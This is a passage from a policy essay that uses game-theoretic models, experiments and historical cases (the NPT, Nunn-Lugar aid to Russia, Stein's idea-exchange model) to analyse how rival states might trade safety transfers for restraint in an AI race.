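A year later Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, reported that adding the conditional strategy "does not influence the dynamics or improve safe outcomes". The 2019 paper had found the same for races short enough for the prize to dominate, which are the only ones the later paper covers. The later paper's race has no fixed length, and after each round there is some probability that another follows. So an uncertain end keeps the bargain from unravelling through backward induction, but the bargain still fails when the prize is large.

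Since copying did not work, Han and colleagues tested other strategies for safe players. In one, a player slows down a rival that was unsafe in the last round, but also slows itself. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both players, safe behaviour prevails throughout the dilemma zone. Elsewhere the same punishment can hold back useful innovation. In another strategy, a player speeds up a rival that was safe, also slowing itself. Han and colleagues give support, staff and the exchange of knowledge as examples of such rewards. This is close to restraint-for-transfer, except that the help makes the rival faster, not safer. In several of the cases they studied, rewards kept choices safe and made development faster, without over-regulation. In terms of the prize condition, the reward can work because it gives back some of the speed that a safe player gives up.

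With the model's numbers, the prize per step equals the market benefit in a race of 2,500 steps. Governments can't convert that figure into years because the model's steps have no set length in calendar time. Each side's beliefs about how close the finish is may matter more than the true distance. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about how close developers are to their goal might strongly influence the race. An official who announces that the decisive breakthrough is two years away may be trying to secure a budget, but a rival that believes the announcement has less reason to keep its side of a bargain.

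### How people played the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people played a small version of this race. Of 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the study. Each played the part of a company and faced one other participant. The payoffs per round were those in the table above, derived from a shared benefit of 4. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 0.2 chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it.

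Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds played unsafely multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. A player who finished behind kept the round payoffs, no matter how unsafely they had played.

The prize can greatly weaken reciprocity. In an average race of nine rounds against a rival that starts safe and then copies, playing unsafe throughout earns 2.4 in the first round, 2 in each of the other eight, and the prize of 100, for 118.4 in all. After allowing for setbacks, this is worth about 107 under the 10 percent cap, 47 under the 60 percent cap and 12 under the 90 percent cap. Two players who both stay safe expect 59 each. Copying therefore deters permanent unsafe play only when the private risk is high. Among four simple strategies, the researchers'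 evolutionary model favours constant unsafe play under the 10 percent cap, opening unsafely and then copying the rival under the 60 percent cap, and opening safely and then copying under the 90 percent cap.

The researchers preregistered two hypotheses, that people would play more safely under the 90 percent cap than under the 60 percent cap, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither. The team added the 10 percent treatment after seeing early results, and the paper is inconsistent about its effect. According to a figure caption, unsafe play was more common under the two higher caps than under the 10 percent cap, but the regression estimates suggest it was less common.

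In exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions, the odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 2.3 times as high in the round after a rival played unsafe as in the round after a rival played safe, holding constant the participant's own last move and position. People evidently respond to a rival's last move even when the game may end at any moment. But in the preplanned mixed-effects analysis, the estimate is smaller and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

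The evidence for the effect in the title, the influence of a participant's position in the race, is weaker than the evidence for the response to the rival. After both had played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe, and those behind were more likely. This estimate is significant only if the analysis accounts for each person's first choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 otherwise), and its sign reverses after a participant's own unsafe move. I would put some weight on the response to the rival and rather little on position.

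Online volunteers playing for small sums are a poor proxy for a defence ministry, and the experiment included neither a disaster that hurt both sides nor a way for players to help each other. Still, the result is a warning for designers of trigger strategies, because copying can spread unsafe play as easily as restraint. In this game, a player who is already half a step behind has a good reason to copy.

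*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran the same game with language models. Over the first five rounds, the human participants played unsafe 56 percent of the time. Seven models ranged from 17 percent (GPT-5-nano) to 83 percent (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano's choices tracked the gap in progress. The paper also gives planners a good reason to be cautious about using simulated races to forecast how a rival would behave. An older, smaller model audited in the study recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

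### When the race can end in a shared disaster

In Han's models the race ends when somebody wins. A race could also end in a disaster for everybody, which gives both sides a reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh work out how large that danger has to be to slow the race in their model of two firms, where disaster becomes possible once capabilities get ahead of safety. A firm's speed runs from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed between these. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. There is no finish line or final prize.

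One of the paper's numerical examples illustrates the result. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, each unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both pace themselves to the safety threshold, profits grow at 0.5. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to each firm's profit growth but risks disaster. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses 1 in profit growth, twice what it would lose if both slowed, because its rival's progress still lowers its profit at the full rate.

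These two numbers separate three regions. The paper measures danger by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard in the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

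Below the lower boundary, each firm can guarantee itself at least the payoff it would get if both raced, simply by racing forever, and that payoff is higher than the one from pacing. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, the authors show that no pattern of threats and promises changes the outcome. In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. The loss from guessing wrong can be small. In their example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm that starts slightly ahead gets 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once. If it slows down first and the rival keeps racing, it gets 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less.

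A conditional bargain can help most in this middle region. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper boundary, a grim trigger sustains permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold if and only if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. This condition is harder to meet if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay.

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader waits for it, possibly after a final sprint. In restraint-for-transfer, the follower holds back instead. A leading state may find it much easier to offer transfers in return for a military rival's restraint than to stand still while that rival closes the gap. Pacing also does not arise from every starting point. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting for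 safety to catch up, so it keeps racing. An arrangement negotiated late may therefore fail even though the same terms would have worked earlier.

Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and the race moves from the middle region to the one where pacing is the only equilibrium. But if the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium when the danger is low enough, however fast safety improves.

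The running example can also include a shared disaster. If each round of rushing brings a 2 percent chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 100 for B, restraint spares B an expected loss of 2 per round, in addition to what it gets from A. The condition v ≥ g + sP becomes v + 2 ≥ g + sP, and the prize needed to break the bargain rises from 40 to 80. These figures are invented, but a negotiator could ask experts how much a year of rushing adds to the chance of winning, and how much it adds to the chance of a disaster that would reach the state doing the rushing.

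Sharing evidence about how advanced systems fail can therefore also be useful, and it requires almost no sacrifice. The evidence could persuade B that the 2 percent risk is real. If B had thought the risk was zero, it might do more to restrain B than another batch of test scenes. Sharing a method that makes B's rushed systems much safer could have the opposite effect, because cutting the 2 percent risk removes part of B's reason to hold back.

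### RAND's models of the US-China race

Two papers from RAND, an American research organisation, apply this kind of reasoning directly to states. Root adds features one at a time to a race between the United States and China, and the prize condition makes his finding that repeated play makes matters worse less surprising. He also adds "wonder weapons" that follow from a breakthrough, which amount to a very large P, and the option of a preemptive strike, which lets a state that fears losing end the race by force. Both make the competition less stable. The cumulative dangers that could make cooperation possible in his model include misuse, proliferation and systems that do not do what people intend. Like the 2 percent in the example, they make continued racing harmful to the racer itself.

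Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar result with a smaller model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this paper means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one gets to AGI first. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of acceleration, both are more likely to accelerate. Cooperation becomes more stable when the risks outweigh the advantage, although the countries may still accelerate.

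Root and Abraham and colleagues differ on how hopeful to be about cooperation, but in both models it depends on the danger being large compared with the prize. Repetition alone is not enough, and both sides must also see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share the same information and view of the risks, which is a strong assumption about governments that keep their most advanced programmes secret.

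Their model also helps to define P. The country that comes second still gets something, because it can adopt the technology once the other has developed it. The temptation to rush therefore depends on the gap between coming first and coming second, which a winner-takes-all estimate overstates. A leader could try to narrow the gap by promising the follower access to the benefits after the race. But the follower would have to trust that promise, because by then the leader would no longer need the follower's restraint, and the follower would have nothing left to withhold if the leader broke its word.

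## Tying transfers to a rival's restraint

The leader could compensate the follower during the race with something that keeps it able to compete, instead of promising it a share of the benefits afterward. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager develop this idea in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they do not use it to make weapons.

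The paper's findings are provisional. It is a July 2022 draft marked "preliminary", with a request not to cite it without permission, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts it, lists no published version. One of its two main results also rests partly on numerical computation.

### A race with an unknown finish

Two states accumulate whole units of basic AI knowledge, and the leader starts G units ahead. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research produces a new unit with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes a failure, such as an accident with an untried design, and every failure lowers each state's payoff by λ. One state's research therefore causes expected damage of λφ to each state per period.

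Knowledge pays as it accumulates. A unit that both states have is worth α/2 per period to each, and a unit that only the leader has is worth α to the leader. At some level of knowledge, a state reaches transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows where that level is. Each discovery at the frontier has the same chance θ of reaching it, however many came before. The state that gets there first receives τ in every later period, the other loses κ in every later period, and neither has any further moves. (This κ, the Greek kappa, has nothing to do with k, the cost of a transfer in the running example.)

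At the end of each period, the leading state can hand over as much of its lead as it likes. Transferred knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried it out.

If the states ignore each other's past conduct, they usually race. In what Stafford and Trager call a perpetual race, both do research until one reaches TAI. In a limited race, a state that falls too far behind drops out.

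Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one older unit, so the gap stays at G. The leader keeps only the final discovery, which reaches TAI. A grim trigger enforces the bargain. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the follower does any research, both states go back to racing for good. The follower gains a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. The leader is certain to reach TAI first, and both states suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting.

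In the running example, the follower's condition (v ≥ g) and the leader's (δ ≥ c/h) don't change from round to round. In this model, a state's payoff from breaking the deal depends on how far apart the two states are.

### Why the bargain may need a middling gap

Stafford and Trager illustrate this with a numerical example in which the discount factor δ is 0.95. Research succeeds in two periods out of five (ν = 0.4), and one frontier discovery in ten brings TAI (θ = 0.1). One state's research causes each side expected damage of 0.25 per period (λφ), and a unit of basic knowledge is worth 0.9 (α). The loser's payoff falls by 4 per period (κ), four times what the winner gains (τ = 1). With these numbers, the bargain works only if the gap is 2. At a gap of 1 the follower would rather race, and at 3 or more the leader would rather stop sharing.

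They present this result as a graph, but the values behind it follow from the model's rules. At this discount factor, a payoff of 1 in every period starting with the next is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19 today. The table gives each side's discounted gains and losses from the moment it decides, excluding income from knowledge it already had. The leader decides just after making a discovery.

| Gap | Leader shares | Leader withholds, then races | Follower stays out | Follower races |
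|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.3 | 32.2 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 35.3 | 34.5 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 35.3 | 35.8 | −2.4 | −8.2 |

The leader is tempted not to share because sharing a unit lowers that unit's value to it from 0.9 per period to 0.45, a total loss of 0.45 × 19 = 8.55. It will accept this loss only if a race would reduce its payoff by more. This is true against a close follower, because the leader might lose the race and then bear κ for ever. As the gap grows, the leader becomes less likely to lose the race, but the loss from sharing stays at 8.55.

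In each period under the deal, the follower expects to gain about 3.08 from new shared units, lose 3.04 from the 4 percent chance that the leader reaches TAI, and lose another 0.25 from the leader's failures. The follower accepts this small net loss because racing from two units behind would be worse. If it were only one unit behind, its chance of overtaking the leader would be good enough to make racing attractive.

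At a gap of 2, the leader gains only 0.8 by sharing, on a total of about 35. A government that overestimated its lead by one unit would stop sharing. Since nobody can count AI knowledge in units, real states could easily make that mistake.

One might expect a large lead to make a race less likely, because the follower gives up. Stafford and Trager find that this happens only if basic advances are not too valuable. If the other numbers stay fixed, the model's rules give two boundaries for α:

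- Below about 0.33, a follower that is far enough behind stops doing research even though the leader shares nothing.
- Between about 0.33 and 0.5, a distant follower would keep racing for the sake of the basic advances alone. The leader is willing to share at any large gap, because a race would bring back the follower's failures.
- Above 0.5, the leader stops sharing once the gap is large enough, and the follower races on. A bargain is then possible only at a middling gap, if at all.

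The case with α at 0.9 belongs to the last group. An intermediate gap is guaranteed to work only if discoveries come often, each has a small chance of bringing TAI, the stakes of TAI are high, and α is not too far above the upper boundary. No gap works if basic advances are valuable enough.

### Why higher stakes can help and money can fail

In a second example, Stafford and Trager reduce the loss from coming second by lowering κ from 4 to 1, with everything else unchanged. The bargain then fails at every gap, although a smaller loss would be expected to make cooperation easier. The follower is now willing to stay out even when it is only one unit behind, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share in order to avoid one. At a gap of 2, the leader's payoff from withholding and racing rises from 34.5 to 36.9, while its payoff from sharing stays at 35.3.

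This seems to contradict the earlier condition v ≥ g + sP, under which a larger prize makes the bargain harder to keep. But that condition describes the follower, and in the 2022 model a higher κ also makes the follower more eager to race. At a gap of 2, raising κ from 1 to 4 reduces the follower's gain from staying out, from 5.9 to 2.2. The bargain survives because the follower could lose that much and still prefer to stay out, whereas the leader had no such margin. So it helps a negotiator to know which side is closer to walking away before emphasizing or downplaying the stakes.

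Regular cash payments can fail because the gap keeps widening until the leader no longer needs to pay. In the model, this happens if the follower would drop out of a race once it was far enough behind. Expecting this, the follower would start racing before the gap got that wide, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The deal then unravels back to the first payment, much as cooperation does when both sides know which round is last.

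This problem is worse when the end of the payments is easier to predict. If discoveries come quickly, the follower can tell fairly precisely when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, the leader may keep paying for a long time even when it is one discovery from the cut-off, and a follower may accept that. So when basic advances are fast but TAI is still far away, sharing knowledge works and money fails. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works. Another advantage of money is that the gap between leader and follower widens, so an unexpected event is less likely to tempt the follower back into the race.

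The leader could also protect its secrets by letting the follower use a system remotely without explaining how it works. But a follower that only has remote access learns little that would help it race, so the arrangement might unravel for the same reason as cash transfers.

### What changes when the transfer is a safety method

The model is about technology in general. The knowledge that states share can include ways to operate a system safely, but no state can invest in safety separately, and failures happen at a fixed rate. Stafford and Trager expect that a bargain would also ease the pressure to cut corners, but they do not test this in the model.

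If A transfers only methods that prevent accidents, the gap widens just as it does with money. Safety methods can also undermine the deal when the transfers keep B competitive. Suppose that, along with its usual units of knowledge, A gives B a method that halves the damage from B's own research, from 0.25 per period to 0.125. This has no effect while B stays out of the race, because B is doing no research. If the deal breaks down, though, the race that follows is less dangerous for both states, so they have less reason to keep the deal. In the numerical case with a gap of 2, A's payoff from withholding and racing rises from 34.5 to about 35.9, above the 35.3 it gets by sharing. At a gap of 1, B still prefers to race, so no gap sustains the deal any longer. Stafford and Trager do not run this case, but it follows from their rules.

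This gives A and B a reason to choose methods that help mainly with conduct the deal allows. If B rushed, test scenes for a targeting aid that leaves the decision to a human operator would help it somewhat, but much less than a method for making fully autonomous strikes reliable would.

A safety method can also change what B decides to field. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, from a preliminary 2022 draft, a state chooses between a more capable version of a technology and a safer one. Making the capable version safer lowers the risk for a state that already uses it, but can tempt a cautious state to switch to it. This response, called risk compensation, can leave the total risk higher than before. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements lower the total risk, and that point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile. This is because a very hostile state may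 already be fielding the riskiest version, so it can't switch to a riskier one.

Safety help may therefore backfire more easily between moderate rivals than between bitter ones, although bitter rivals are the least likely to offer it. The chance of backfire gives A another reason to ask for restraint. If A shares its library on condition that B does not field a more autonomous system, the condition gives A something in return and stops B from using the added safety to take more risk.

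### Civilian nuclear help in return for renouncing the bomb

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, is Stafford and Trager's main historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division into haves and have-nots, and they insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1958, US intelligence had estimated that some of them could build a bomb within ten years.

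The superpowers revised their draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Article IV commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, which must not hold back their economic or technological development. *The IAEA Solution* treats this as an example of the middling gap. The superpowers made concessions because several states were close to a bomb, and most others signed because they were further from one and wanted the help.

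Dane Swango disputed in 2014 that the treaty was a trade. He argued that the United States did not intend to commit to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to help some states that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager, who report his argument, reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to persuading the states that had to give something up. The two views are partly compatible, because Swango's is about American intentions and theirs is about what was needed to get states to sign.

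Giving help to outsiders is the more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the arrangement. If a state can get the transfer without showing restraint, the transfer gives it no reason to show any. According to research by Rebecca Gibbons (2020), cited by Stafford and Trager, most major suppliers required recipients to join nonproliferation agreements only after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and the prospect of help then persuaded some states to join the NPT. A leader in AI would face the same problem if a third country offered B similar testing tools without conditions.

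Scholars also dispute whether civilian nuclear assistance spread the ability to build weapons. *The IAEA Solution* cites studies in which states that received assistance were more likely to seek and eventually acquire weapons. One of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that joining the NPT made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Such correlations are hard to interpret because a government considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a "robust debate" over whether the regime built around the IAEA has done more harm than good.

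The type of technology shared probably matters more than the total amount of help. Enrichment, which concentrates the uranium isotope that bombs need, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, are the most sensitive steps. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton counted 71 states, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities, but only 15 that ran enrichment or reprocessing plants. Countries that own enrichment technology mostly refuse to sell it. The European consortium Urenco supplied centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as a "black box", so that the operators could not learn the classified design. Even so, Iran, Pakistan and North Korea enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology taken illicitly from Urenco. A leader that shares widely but holds back the most sensitive part can still lose that part to theft.

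The regime's overall record is mixed. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and nine have, far fewer than President Kennedy warned of in 1963. In The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, concedes that the regime failed to stop several countries but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

The treaty is a weaker precedent for a race between great powers than these figures suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union were both ahead and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. Many of the states that renounced the bomb had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Stafford and Trager themselves expect such states to accept risks that major powers would not when giving up a technology. B would have no such protector, so A might have to offer much more.

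### When the United States could not certify Russia

After the Cold War, the United States tried a more direct kind of conditional safety help with a former enemy. In November 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed $400 million of defence money to be used to help the Soviet Union and its successors secure and destroy weapons. The effort grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which the U.S. Senate's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Act of 2007* (2007), a bill that Lugar introduced, credits with deactivating 6,934 nuclear warheads and destroying 637 intercontinental ballistic missiles.

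Congress attached six conditions, which Woolf (2012), in *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, sets out. Each year, the president had to certify that a recipient was "committed to" the following:

- putting substantial resources of its own into destroying the weapons;
- forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs;
- keeping material from dismantled warheads out of new ones;
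- helping the United States verify the destruction;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- respecting human rights.

The law did not define a "substantial" investment or "legitimate" needs, which gave the president a lot of discretion. The Clinton administration had doubts about Russia's compliance with the chemical and biological weapons agreements, but certified Russia for several years because President Yeltsin had given verbal assurances. The Bush administration had the same information and refused to certify Russia.

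*Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002) reports that American officials objected to the little access Russia had given to its military biological facilities and to its keeping people from the old offensive programme in important posts. They also considered its declaration of chemical weapons incomplete. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman answered that the United States had offered no "concrete facts" and that such questions belonged in the existing consultations.

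After the refusal, the affected departments could still spend money already committed but could not start new projects, so more work stalled as contracts ran out. The Energy Department's nonproliferation programmes in Russia had no such condition and carried on.

In August 2002, President Bush signed a temporary waiver that released about $450 million of frozen Pentagon money and $70 million for State Department programmes (Digges, 2002). The freeze had stalled security improvements at ten Russian weapons sites, training to make guards at storage sites more reliable, and the dismantling of two missile submarines. Although the United States had frozen the money over Russia's secrecy, the freeze also delayed a visit by American officials to verify a plutonium store.

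The waiver was due to expire on 1 October. A congressional aide told Digges that without a permanent waiver, yearly recertification would leave gaps of six to ten months in the programme. Congress then allowed waivers for three years and, starting with the 2006 defence authorization, without a time limit. It kept separate conditions for a plant at Shchuch'ye that was to destroy Russian chemical weapons, and waived those one year at a time. The U.S. Code's *Authority for programs to facilitate cooperative threat reduction* (2011) records that Congress removed the certification requirement in 2007.

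The freeze doesn't seem to have got Washington what it wanted. Woolf wrote in 2012 that Russia still had not provided complete information about its biological weapons complex or full access to it. In August 2002 Russian scientists disclosed new details of a suspicious smallpox outbreak from 1971, but the congressional aide who spoke to Digges saw "no connection at all" with the waiver. The episode was a weak test of the threat, however, because the cut-off was partial and short. The administration had asked Congress on 21 March for authority to waive the restriction, before it told Moscow in early April that it could not certify Russia, so Moscow had good reason to expect the money to return.

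In the running example's terms, e was probably larger than k for much of this help. A poorly guarded Russian warhead endangered the United States, so stopping the help hurt the United States too. Lugar called the halt to new projects "a dangerous situation". Senator Jesse Helms, who appeared to favour the cut-off, argued that the aid let Russia spend its own money on illicit weapons. A safety transfer can have the same effect if it frees B's engineers from writing tests and B moves them to the work that A fears. A should count this effect in k. If it is large enough, k can exceed e even for a method that makes both sides safer.

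### Choosing the terms

Some of the six conditions concerned conduct closely tied to the help, such as keeping old warhead material out of new weapons, while others concerned unrelated conduct, such as the treatment of minorities. A long list gives the donor more to bargain over, but a dispute about any item can then stop work that has nothing to do with it. The Shchuch'ye conditions differed in how easily Russia could show it had met them. One required Russia to commit at least $25 million a year to destroying chemical weapons, which anyone could check against a budget. Another required information about the stockpile that the United States judged "full and accurate", so Russia could meet it only by convincing its critics.

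A and B would do better with a condition like the budget figure. They could dispute any claim that "B develops military AI responsibly." A narrower condition, "B fields no system that can fire this missile without an operator's command," addresses the accident that A's test library is meant to prevent. B could continue related research, much as states without nuclear weapons may research civilian nuclear technology.

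When A, the state sharing safety work, alone judges whether B has held back, B bears the risk that a new government in A will read the same evidence differently. Let u be the probability that A stops sharing for a year even though B has held back. If the prize for winning adds 1.5 per round to B's gain from rushing, B keeps to the deal only if (1 − u) × 3 is at least 1 + 1.5, so the deal fails once u exceeds one sixth. A change of administration in Washington could plausibly create a risk that large.

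A neutral body modeled on the IAEA could reduce this risk. IAEA inspectors can compare the uranium or plutonium that enters a plant with what leaves it, because the quantity changes only inside a reactor. This gives them only statistical confidence, but it can expose cheating early. Inspectors of AI restraint would have nothing as easy to measure. A and B could still agree in advance on what evidence would count as a breach, and on a period for consultation before A stops any transfers.

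A's threat to stop a transfer is credible only if A would be better off stopping it. Suppose A has two packages, each worth 3 a year to B. Sending the first, which might be help with guarding warheads, takes 2 from A's payoff but adds 2.5 by lowering shared risk. Sending the second, the test library, takes 2 and adds only 1. If A ties both to B's restraint, B appears to risk losing 6 a year. But after a violation, A would still gain 0.5 by sending the first package, and B can work this out. B therefore risks losing only the 3 from the test library.

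A does better to promise the first package unconditionally and put conditions only on the second. The United States ended up with a similar split by accident in 2002, because the law's conditions did not cover the Energy Department's programmes. A could also let existing contracts finish and withhold only new ones, which limits the danger but delays the punishment.

Under the original law, new help stopped by default unless the president certified Russia. Such a default can make a threat more credible, because a leader who would prefer to forgive must first persuade a legislature. It also stops help that the leader wants to continue, and in 2002 it took months to restore the money. When Congress first allowed waivers beyond a single year, it required the president to report what conduct prevented certification, why the waiver served American security, and how he planned to bring about compliance.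 This kept the dispute alive while the work continued. But a domestic law binds a government only as long as its legislature agrees, so the threat has little effect on a follower that expects the law to be repealed.

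## Trading disclosure for disclosure

Two US administrations drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence about Russia's conduct. A state that shares its safety methods in return for the other side's methods, rather than for restraint, at least receives something it can examine and test. The patience condition for that exchange, δ ≥ (k − e)/v, assumes that every disclosure is genuine, new and worth the full v to its receiver. Rivals have good reasons to send something worse, so whoever designs the exchange also has to ask why either side would keep producing methods worth sending, and how the other side could recognise them.

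### Why competitors might exchange ideas honestly

Jeremy Stein's *Conversations among Competitors* (2008) models two rival manufacturers that take turns offering each other ideas. Firm A starts with an idea. If it reveals the idea, firm B has a probability r of thinking of an improvement, which B can reveal or keep. If B reveals it, A has the same probability of improving on that, and so on. Neither firm can find an improvement without knowing the previous idea.

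Each idea lowers a firm's production costs, and each new idea saves a fixed fraction d of what the previous one saved. A fraction w of each firm's customers could also buy from the rival, and a firm earns money on those customers only if its costs are lower than the rival's.

Suppose that A has just found an idea that saves it 1. If A keeps quiet, the idea earns it the full 1, of which 1 − w comes from its own customers and w from the contested ones. If A reveals the idea, it gives up the w, but the conversation continues. With probability r another idea worth d follows, with probability r² a further one worth d², and so on. Both firms end up knowing all of these ideas, so A profits from them only on its own customers. It expects

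(1 − w)(1 + rd + r²d² + …) = (1 − w)/(1 − rd).

This is at least 1 if rd ≥ w. A therefore reveals its idea if the chance of a reply, multiplied by the reply's relative value, is at least as large as the share of customers the firms compete for. In one of Stein's examples, r is 0.5 and d is 0.95, so honest talk can survive if the firms compete for at most 47.5 percent of their customers.

When the condition holds, the conversation ends only when one firm runs out of ideas. The number of ideas already exchanged makes no difference, because the value of the next idea and the advantage from hiding it both shrink as the exchange goes on. But if both firms knew that the finder of the tenth idea would keep it, the finder of the ninth would expect no reply and keep that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier idea, so neither firm would share even the first. Much the same happens when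 two states know the last year of their bargain.

Stein also shows that firms never talk honestly if each can find its next idea without the other's help. In that case firm A can send firm B a worthless idea, and B keeps replying honestly because it discovers the lie only after the conversation, when it tries to use the idea. If ideas build on each other, a misled B cannot find the next improvement, so A loses B's reply by lying. The disclosure bargain described earlier avoids the problem of undetected lies by assuming that each state sees, every round, whether the other has shared.

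Sharing some safety methods helps the recipient find something new to share in return. For example, state A might send state B test scenes in which A's targeting software fails. B runs its own software on them, finds a related failure that A has never seen, and sends back scenes that show it. A general checklist for test officers would suit this kind of exchange less well, because B could write its own without reading A's.

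Suppose, in the running example, that A loses a net 1 by making a delivery and that B has only a probability r of finding something to send back in the next round, worth 3 to A. Counting only the methods it receives, A gains by sharing if 3δr ≥ 1. At a δ of 0.9, A therefore has no reason to start unless it expects B's laboratories to answer at least about 37% of its deliveries.

In Stein's model, a conversation ends when one firm falls silent, whether it has no idea or is hiding one, so the firms never need to accuse each other. States would probably want to resume sharing after a year without results, since their laboratories keep working, but they would then find it hard to tell a rival that is hiding its ideas from one that has none.

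### When one side has much more to give

Stein extends the model to a chain of firms, where each firm talks to one neighbour and then decides whether to talk to the next. A firm that has learned a lot is less willing to continue the chain, because its latest idea contains all the earlier ones. Sharing it would give the newcomer all of them at once, in the hope of getting one improvement back.

The same formula applies when the leader begins with several ideas and the follower with none. The table keeps r at 0.5 and d at 0.95. The 10 percent row is Stein's example, and the others follow from his formula.

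| Share of customers the firms compete for | Largest stock of ideas with which the leader still opens the exchange |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 40% | 1 |
| 50% | The leader never opens it |

Military rivals compete over far more than a tenth of what matters to them, which would put them low in this table. Exchange is somewhat more likely with safety methods, because A benefits when B's systems fail less often, whereas the firms in Stein's model gain nothing directly from a rival's knowledge. A leader can also start by sharing a method that makes sense on its own. For example, B can learn about fog from a set of foggy scenes without seeing the rest of A's library.

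Methods that A shares with B could also reach third countries. Stein finds that rough ideas spread widely while refined ones stay within small groups, so B would be slow to pass A's best methods to its own competitors. B might share them with its allies, though, since it may gain from making those allies stronger.

Unequal value can stop an exchange even when both sides are honest. If B's disclosures are worth only 1 to A, A stops, although B would gladly continue. B could make up the difference by sharing records of its software's failures. These would be valuable to A even if B's testing methods were years behind, because only B knows how its software behaves with its own operators, on its own coast, when one of A's patrol ships comes near.

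The United States and China were unequal partners in nuclear cooperation from the start. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn. The United States led in all three and was eager to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. A leading state can therefore be eager to cooperate for reasons other than learning its partner's methods.

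### Judging what arrives

B's disclosure may be trivial, repeating what A already knows, or stale, describing a method that worked against last year's decoys. It may also be false, reporting results B never obtained or omitting the step that makes the method work.

Suppose that B sends a worthless file at no loss to itself. B gets 3 in that round instead of 2, as if it had sent nothing, but A may not notice. Let m be the probability that A finds out before the next round. Under the compensating punishment, B shares for one round while A withholds, so B loses 3 in the next round, worth 2.7 today. This deters B if 2.7m ≥ 1, so A has to catch at least 37 percent of worthless files. Under the grim trigger, B would lose future payoffs worth 18 today, and catching 6 percent would be enough. But the grim trigger would also end the exchange permanently if A mistook a single honest method for a worthless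 one.

Delay makes the problem worse. If the flaw takes longer to surface and the same one-round punishment arrives five rounds later, B values that loss at only about 1.8 today, and A has to catch more than half of the worthless files.

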